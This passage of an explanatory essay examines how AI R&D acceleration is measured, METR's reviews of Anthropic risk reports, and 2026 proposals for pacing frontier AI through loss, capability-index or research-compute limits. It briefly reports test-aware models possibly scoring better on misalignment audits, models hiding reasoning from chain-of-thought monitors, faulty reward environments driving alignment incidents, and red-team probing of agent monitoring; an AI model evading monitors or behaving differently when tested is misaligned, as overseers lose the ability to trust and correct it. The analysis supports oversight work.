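where s is the importance of coding. If s is one half and other work stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output by 8^0.5, or 2.8. Kwa found that every model he considered gave an increase of more than double. But he assumed that a line of code was as useful and as concise as before 2025. If half of the new code is padding, the useful amount has only quadrupled, and the same formula gives exactly 2. Kwa noted that some of his METR colleagues disagreed with him, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

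Outsiders can attack a company's oversight system, so they can test it more directly than they can test a share of research. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. In October one person each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Such exercises can't rule out further vulnerabilities, but their results don't depend on the companies' figures.

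OpenAI's September post shows why the division of compute matters. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers shifted compute to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Someone who saw only the total would have thought the restriction had almost no effect. Satellite images of a data centre can reveal its capacity but not this kind of shift.

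### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its grounds

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it has asked METR to review several of them. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It received an unredacted version and promised to publish an updated review if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinion. Such a reviewer can compare the public argument with evidence that other readers never see, but it mostly has to judge the case that the company chose to make.

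METR has been willing to publish unwelcome judgements. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the number of people surveyed and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own evidence that people answer such questions badly. In an updated review, METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

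Anthropic's next report, in August, was 186 pages long. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because its best tests of research tasks had saturated. Saturation had already made launch-day scores less useful, and here it also left less evidence for judging safety.

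METR reviewed the misalignment section on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

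Anthropic and METR gave the same risk rating for different reasons, which a reader who saw only the rating would miss. If the risk is low because models have limited ability, it should rise with each more capable model, whereas good safeguards may keep it low as models improve.

The section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report shows how rounding can change the message. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*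 (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The same day, 5 November, METR published a much larger investigation, for which it examined Anthropic's data rather than reviewing the company's argument. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of its models for the analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted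 access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence was Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which METR estimated that the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

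The figure dropped to 1.4 when other developers' models were included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Only the first explanation would mean that 1.9 is too high, and the public figures aren't enough to tell which is right.

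METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's contribution. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

The unreleased models strongly influenced the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. Adding the internal models, whose scores only Anthropic could supply, makes that argument hard to defend and raises an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

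METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a table describing what it could and could not discuss.

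Anthropic's reason is serious, since a report meant to warn about rapid progress could speed it up. Withholding the information also protects a commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. The company's view of what is safe to disclose can also change, since it published some of its loss curves only a month later.

Most readers, then, have to rely on METR's reputation instead of the evidence. METR is a better guarantor than Anthropic because it has no models to sell and has criticised the company in public. But an expert who distrusts the conclusion can't repeat the analysis, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so it wasn't conclusive even for those who saw it. LIBOR required more trust than this, because nobody comparable to METR had looked at the estimates that banks submitted.

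News reports shortened the claim and made it stronger. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that, according to an independent monitoring group, Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It omitted that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks. Epoch's hand grades had improved much less than capability scores, so speed on such tasks may be a poor guide to speed on work that requires judgement.

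### A threshold that Anthropic applied to itself

The factor of two matters because Anthropic had written it into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the test in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more compute or other resources.

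In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The statement appeared in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the company had already met the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

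METR's estimate could not have settled the question by itself. It covered well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR also used a different baseline from the policy's, comparing the present with March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already helping with some research. The ratio to an earlier period without that help could be higher, or lower if Anthropic had once sustained a faster pace for other reasons. And with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, no analysis of these scores can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

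The words "or expects" partly solve this problem by letting Anthropic act before the measurements are certain. They also make the threshold harder for anyone else to enforce, because an outside evaluator with access to the data can check a statement about the past year, but only Anthropic knows what it expects of its next model.

A false statement in a securities filing carries more legal risk than one in a blog post, since investors can sue over it. That is a reason to take the announcement seriously, though it doesn't rule out bias, because some investors would welcome the news that a company's products are improving twice as fast. But admitting this also exposes Anthropic to demands for caution, and the company had avoided admitting it in August.

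Here a company's report about itself triggered a rule, as a count of training operations does under California's law. But California's legislature set the threshold in that law, while Anthropic chose the indicator, set the threshold, held the data and announced the result. Anthropic can also rewrite the rule. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the risk thresholds had changed from fairly simple statements to more detailed ones. The added detail may make them better tests, but it also makes the company's present position harder to compare with its earlier promises.

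### Who should set the standard

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that arrangements like this gain legitimacy from the language of technical standards. The US standards agency defines a technical standard as an agreed way of doing something, developed by subject experts and usually approved by a recognised body. Companies and officials often talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards, even though a single developer may have written them without wider agreement. In June 2025, for example, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made evaluations central to its work.

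According to Abdu and Jacobs, this way of talking moves decisions from regulators to companies, and from experts in fields such as privacy or civil rights to experts in AI. A company that tests its model for fairness has already decided what fairness means, and the resulting number can make that decision look technical. They also note that the same evaluations often serve as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation.

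OpenAI used the language they describe in its September post, writing that publishing its methods should help the field towards "shared standards of measurement". But OpenAI also argued that the law should require AI companies to track their progress in automating research, which suggests that it isn't only trying to keep regulators away.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* offers a strong reply, arguing that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. METR's experience supports this, because the unreleased models and redacted records changed its view. The complaint about displaced experts is also weaker here than for fairness or privacy, because AI researchers are the experts on how AI research works.

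However, the reply only shows that developers must supply the data, not that they should also define the measures or decide when their results cross a threshold. They already share some of this work. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity using categories that Epoch AI had devised, and both OpenAI and Anthropic report versions of Epoch's capability index. Companies also keep their own financial records, but they don't write the accounting rules or certify their own accounts.

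Anthropic says it plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the three it published in September. With several evaluators, the public would depend less on METR's judgement. But if they work under the same terms as METR did, Anthropic will still decide which evidence everyone else can read. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment itself, which would take that decision away from the company.

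## The 2026 dispute over which measure should pace AI development

In 2026 leading AI companies began to discuss pacing, or limiting the speed of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that AI was doing a growing share of their research. If that continued, AI systems might soon design their own successors without much human oversight, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies had also agreed to develop safety standards under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

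A company that promises to stop at a certain point needs a way to tell when it has reached that point. Between 17 November and 4 December, people proposed three measures: the pretraining loss of new models, a combination of tests on finished models, and the compute companies use for research.

### OpenAI proposes a limit on loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for pretraining loss on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss, which it calls log-perplexity, of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He wrote that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures.

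The calculation averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the actual tokens. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model sees "I" and gives "really" a probability of 10%, then gives "like" 50% and "chocolate" 2%, the negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, which average 2.30. Perplexity is e^2.30, or about 10, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

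On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% (e^−0.99) for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model. Pachocki noted that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expected more "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, but didn't know what they would be.

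Pachocki proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on log-perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to current monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

Loss is attractive as a basis for limits because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when it can still decide against that stage.

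*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki admitted. Companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare, have little connection to tests that people can act on, and leave out advances made after pretraining. Text is also never completely predictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.5, a fall in loss from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove a quarter of the avoidable error, but a fall from 0.7 to 0.6 would remove half.

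Loss is weakly connected to practical tests, which makes it hard to choose where to set a limit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be extrapolated from OpenAI's recent models, without any measurement of danger at that level.

### Why two companies' losses can't be compared directly

Scores divided by the number of tokens can't be compared fairly when models split text differently. Suppose a second model splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and gives "choc" a probability of 2% and then "olate" a probability of 100%. It predicts the sentence exactly as well as the first model, but dividing the same total of 6.91 by four tokens instead of three gives 1.73 instead of 2.30. Dividing by the number of characters removes the difference. The predicted text has 22 characters, counting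 spaces, so both models score 0.31 per character.

David Manheim, one of the two researchers who classified the variants of Goodhart's law in 2018, raised this problem on the day of Pachocki's post. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Manheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so without an adjustment they would look considerably closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that they weren't proposing a specific rule and that the adjustment was easy. Manheim still objected that competitors shouldn't have to explain why a rule must be corrected to be fair to them.

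The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve, because GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this change. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and so tends to use fewer tokens for the same text, which would make the improvement between the two models look smaller than it was.

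A fair comparison also requires testing the models on the same text, preferably of several kinds. Smith, Richardson, Dodge and colleagues (2023) built the Paloma benchmark from 546 kinds of English text and code, because a model that predicts one kind well may not predict another well. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared dataset for the leading companies fairly easily.

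A model can have a lower loss than another on the same text and still be less accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a lower loss only if it is also sufficiently more accurate. Suppose model A's first choice is right for 90 tokens in 100. It gives the correct token a probability of 70% in those cases and 20% in the other ten, for a loss of 0.48. Model B's first choice is right for 95 tokens. It gives the correct token a probability of 99% in those cases but only 0.001% in the other five. Its loss is higher, at 0.59, because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss.

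### Did progress really become seven times faster?

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of his data, which came from 13 models and a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase. The paper fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded the unreleased model.

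Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, or in almost a year and a half at the older rate. Pachocki expects new capabilities in the range that starts at 0.70.

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI had conceded that its test set was small. But chance alone probably doesn't explain the shape. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2 and the set contained 100,000 independent tokens, the standard error would be 2/√100,000, or about 0.006, much less than the drop of about 0.15 in log-perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

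A small test set is a bigger problem if it is also unrepresentative. Ord pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test made of code could exaggerate their general improvement. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured 19 open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training cutoffs. The models' losses on the three types of data correlated strongly, which makes Ord's explanation less likely, although OpenAI's training data may be more unusual than that of open models.

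Capability indices did not accelerate nearly as much as loss did. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from later training. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes another part of the explanation, which METR suggested on 5 December. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Most benchmarks let a model write at length before answering, whereas log-perplexity measures only how well it predicts the next token. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

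### Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its own losses or explain why loss was a poor measure. Kaplan did both on 4 December, in the post where he also disclosed how little compute most Claude models had needed. 机器之心 reports that loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's strongest internal model reached 0.225 that November.

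These numbers are much lower than OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's models are better. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company used its own data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves. Anthropic's curve also steepened, though much less than METR found at OpenAI. Its loss fell about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026, roughly 2.4 times as fast.

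Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it to set a limit, mainly because it doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. As evidence, he compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table applies two invented limits to these figures, a minimum loss of 0.89 and a maximum index score of 140.

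| Model | Loss | Index score | Under the loss limit | Under the index limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |

The loss limit stops GPT-4.5 and lets through two models that score higher, while the index limit does the opposite. Moving the loss limit to 0.903 would also stop o3, but only because of a 0.002 difference, which is too small to trust on a small test set. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives their index scores as 130, 133 and 140.

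Kaplan's case can also be made from public data. Epoch AI's public index has o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06, close to Anthropic's figures. Epoch also finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

A limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before o3. This is less absurd than it looks if the purpose is to limit what companies can build next, because OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 the kind of reinforcement learning that produced o3, and the result would probably have been stronger than o3. Pachocki had acknowledged that loss is an incomplete measure and proposed using other measurements alongside it. The comparison is therefore a strong argument against a limit on loss alone, which he hadn't proposed.

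Ivanov tried to estimate how much a loss limit would slow progress. The method predicts a model's index score from its loss and its release date, so the effect of the date shows how fast scores rise when loss stays the same. For the 19 open-weight models, scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, against 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight reasoning models overall. The ratio is

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%,

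with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If leading companies resemble these developers, a limit would at most roughly halve the pace. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers so neatly, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

### How easily a developer could worsen its loss

Under a loss limit, developers would want a worse score, the reverse of the usual situation in Goodhart's law, and Kaplan argues that they could get one with almost no sacrifice. As 机器之心 explains, a developer could change how training slows down near the end, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. None of these changes would necessarily weaken the finished model. Loss could even rise without any intention to cheat, because customers don't pay for low loss and nobody would have much reason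 to prevent the increase.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. A milder version would be harder to notice. Suppose a developer trained a model to give a probability of one in a million to 1% of the tokens in the test text. That would add about

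0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 0.14

to its log-perplexity. GPT-6.2 Astra would go from 0.761 to about 0.90, level with o3.

Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data and training the model a little further to see whether hidden ability returns. But some changes are ambiguous, because a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps, and either choice could affect the model's ordinary loss. In the comments on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that a developer could surely raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Manheim agreed that deliberate sabotage on a particular dataset would be easy, but said loss was still harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives.

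Kaplan contends that a capability index gives more protection, because a company that wants a lower score must either make its product worse or lie. But a developer could also stay under a limit by reporting an accurate score at a weak setting. Test settings differ in Anthropic's own chart, which compares Claude models at their best internal settings with OpenAI's models at their public ones. The threat of losing customers is also little deterrent when only the company's own researchers use the model.

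### Whether a loss limit would make training riskier

If companies couldn't improve pretraining, they would probably take smaller base models and apply much more reinforcement learning. They might also move ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit. Kaplan argues that this would be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If one rewards the wrong behaviour, intensive training can amplify it. Faulty environments have contributed to some recent alignment incidents.

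Kaplan also published scores from an automated audit of four models that went through later training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. 机器之心 gives them as 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it might be in a test. That awareness may have lowered its score. The comparison also provides little evidence about the effects of heavier reinforcement learning, since Anthropic didn't vary the amount of it on the same base model.

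OpenAI is concerned that stronger pretraining creates its own risk, because as loss falls, models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan concedes this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models, but he argues that monitor models will improve along with the models they watch. Each company has evidence that one stage of training creates risk, but neither has measured the two risks on a common scale.

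Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning, instead of setting a limit on loss alone, and to track three other things: the general capability of finished models, using an index such as the ECI; how well a model can evade monitoring; and how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved. Evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, an arrangement both OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to. Anthropic also said it planned to share data with OpenAI and other developers.

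This set covers more of what people fear, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores. But the measures can conflict. If a new model scores higher on capability and is also easier to monitor, someone has to decide whether it may go ahead. A single number leaves less to judgement, and Porter argues that this is why people who distrust one another often prefer one.

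Amodei had meanwhile suggested that companies wait some days before using a newly trained model for capability research, so that evaluators could test it first. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models from theft. Outsiders can count days more easily than they can check a loss, if they know when training began or ended.

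### Limiting the compute spent on research

The earliest proposal came on 17 November from Dean and Larsen (2026), who had both worked on the *AI 2027* scenario. Their paper, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggested limiting the share of its compute that a company may spend on making AI more capable. The limit applies to research as well as to individual models, so it would also cover work on better algorithms, training data and reinforcement learning.

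Each company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the person responsible and, for research, the code and data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. People and AI classifiers would label each job. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects not labeled as capability research. A third-party auditor would check the result.

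In the example that Dean and Larsen give, a company without a limit spends 64% of its compute on capability research. Another 2% serves customers whose conversations later feed into training, which brings the total to 66%. A limit of 20% would cut capability research by

(66 − 20) / 66 ≈ 70%.

In the same example, the share of compute used to serve customers rises to 51%. The company could therefore earn money from much of the capacity it took away from research, so the limit would cost less than it first appears.

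Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat. Such a company could run experiments on computers that its logs don't cover, or label capability research as something else. Some customers also pay for services that keep no transcripts, which gives an auditor less to inspect. Dean and Larsen think stricter auditing could keep the error at about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a limit of 20% might be using 26%, almost a third more. They recommend publishing the figures where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial filings.

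Defining capability research may be harder than counting chips. A tool that finds faults in training data, for example, could make a model both safer and more capable. A broad definition would count work on that tool against the limit, which would discourage some safety research, while a narrow one would let companies present ordinary improvements as safety work. Auditors would have to judge many such cases, and they would understand the projects less well than the people running them do.

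### What happens when a limit ends

A company that obeys a loss limit can keep discovering better training methods without using them. Critics call this unused progress an overhang. Suppose research triples the efficiency of training in a year, the slower of the two estimates used for compute thresholds. If the 2020 scaling law applied to OpenAI's test set, the first unrestricted model at the old level of compute would have a log-perplexity of

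0.732 × 3^(−0.05) ≈ 0.69.

A single training run would take OpenAI into the range that worries Pachocki. Somebody could also steal the unused methods in the meantime. This is one reason Stein-Perlman prefers limits on research compute, with waiting periods as a second choice.

Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing down creates an overhang. Under a limit on research compute, a company keeps its chips and could return them all to capability research in a day. A waiting period leaves it with a stronger model it hasn't yet used. They still think a loss limit would be worth having because it buys time, and they would prefer one that also restricted pretraining research. But they suspect that today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a loss limit would come too late to prevent one.

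### Who could measure, verify and cheat

| Proposal | Who can measure it | Who could verify it | Easiest way to cheat | Whom it would restrict first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss limit, with other measurements (Pachocki) | The developer, before reinforcement learning | An auditor with access to the base model and a shared test set | Make the loss look worse | Companies with the strongest pretraining |
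| Capability index and other tests (Kaplan) | The developer, or outsiders once a model is public | Evaluators working inside the company | Test at weak settings or choose favourable tests | Companies with the strongest finished models |
| Research compute (Dean and Larsen) | The developer, from its logs | An auditor with access to logs, code and chips | Mislabel research or use other computers | Companies that spend the largest share on capability research |

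All three proposals depend on access that only a developer can give, at least for the unreleased models that matter most. Loss is the easiest to verify when a developer publishes its base model, as Ivanov's work shows, but the leading companies don't publish theirs. Research compute is the hardest to verify because an auditor has to look for work that may be missing from the records. An index is easier to verify than research compute but harder than loss, since outsiders can test each model on release and notice if it scores far above what the company had reported.

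OpenAI would benefit from a loss limit in some ways. It could still use reinforcement learning, and a version without the token adjustment would restrict Anthropic sooner. But OpenAI gave its rivals valuable information, and a limit would hold back the base models it was improving unusually fast.

Anthropic runs its own version of the index it prefers, and its objections, if accepted, would leave it freer to train stronger base models. But a limit based on that index would probably stop Anthropic first, because its internal model from November scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may, however, have a stronger unreleased model whose score Anthropic doesn't know.

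Dean and Larsen sell no models and would bear none of the commercial cost of the limit they propose. But they have publicly forecast that automated research could bring rapid and dangerous progress, and their proposal appeals most to people who already accept that forecast.
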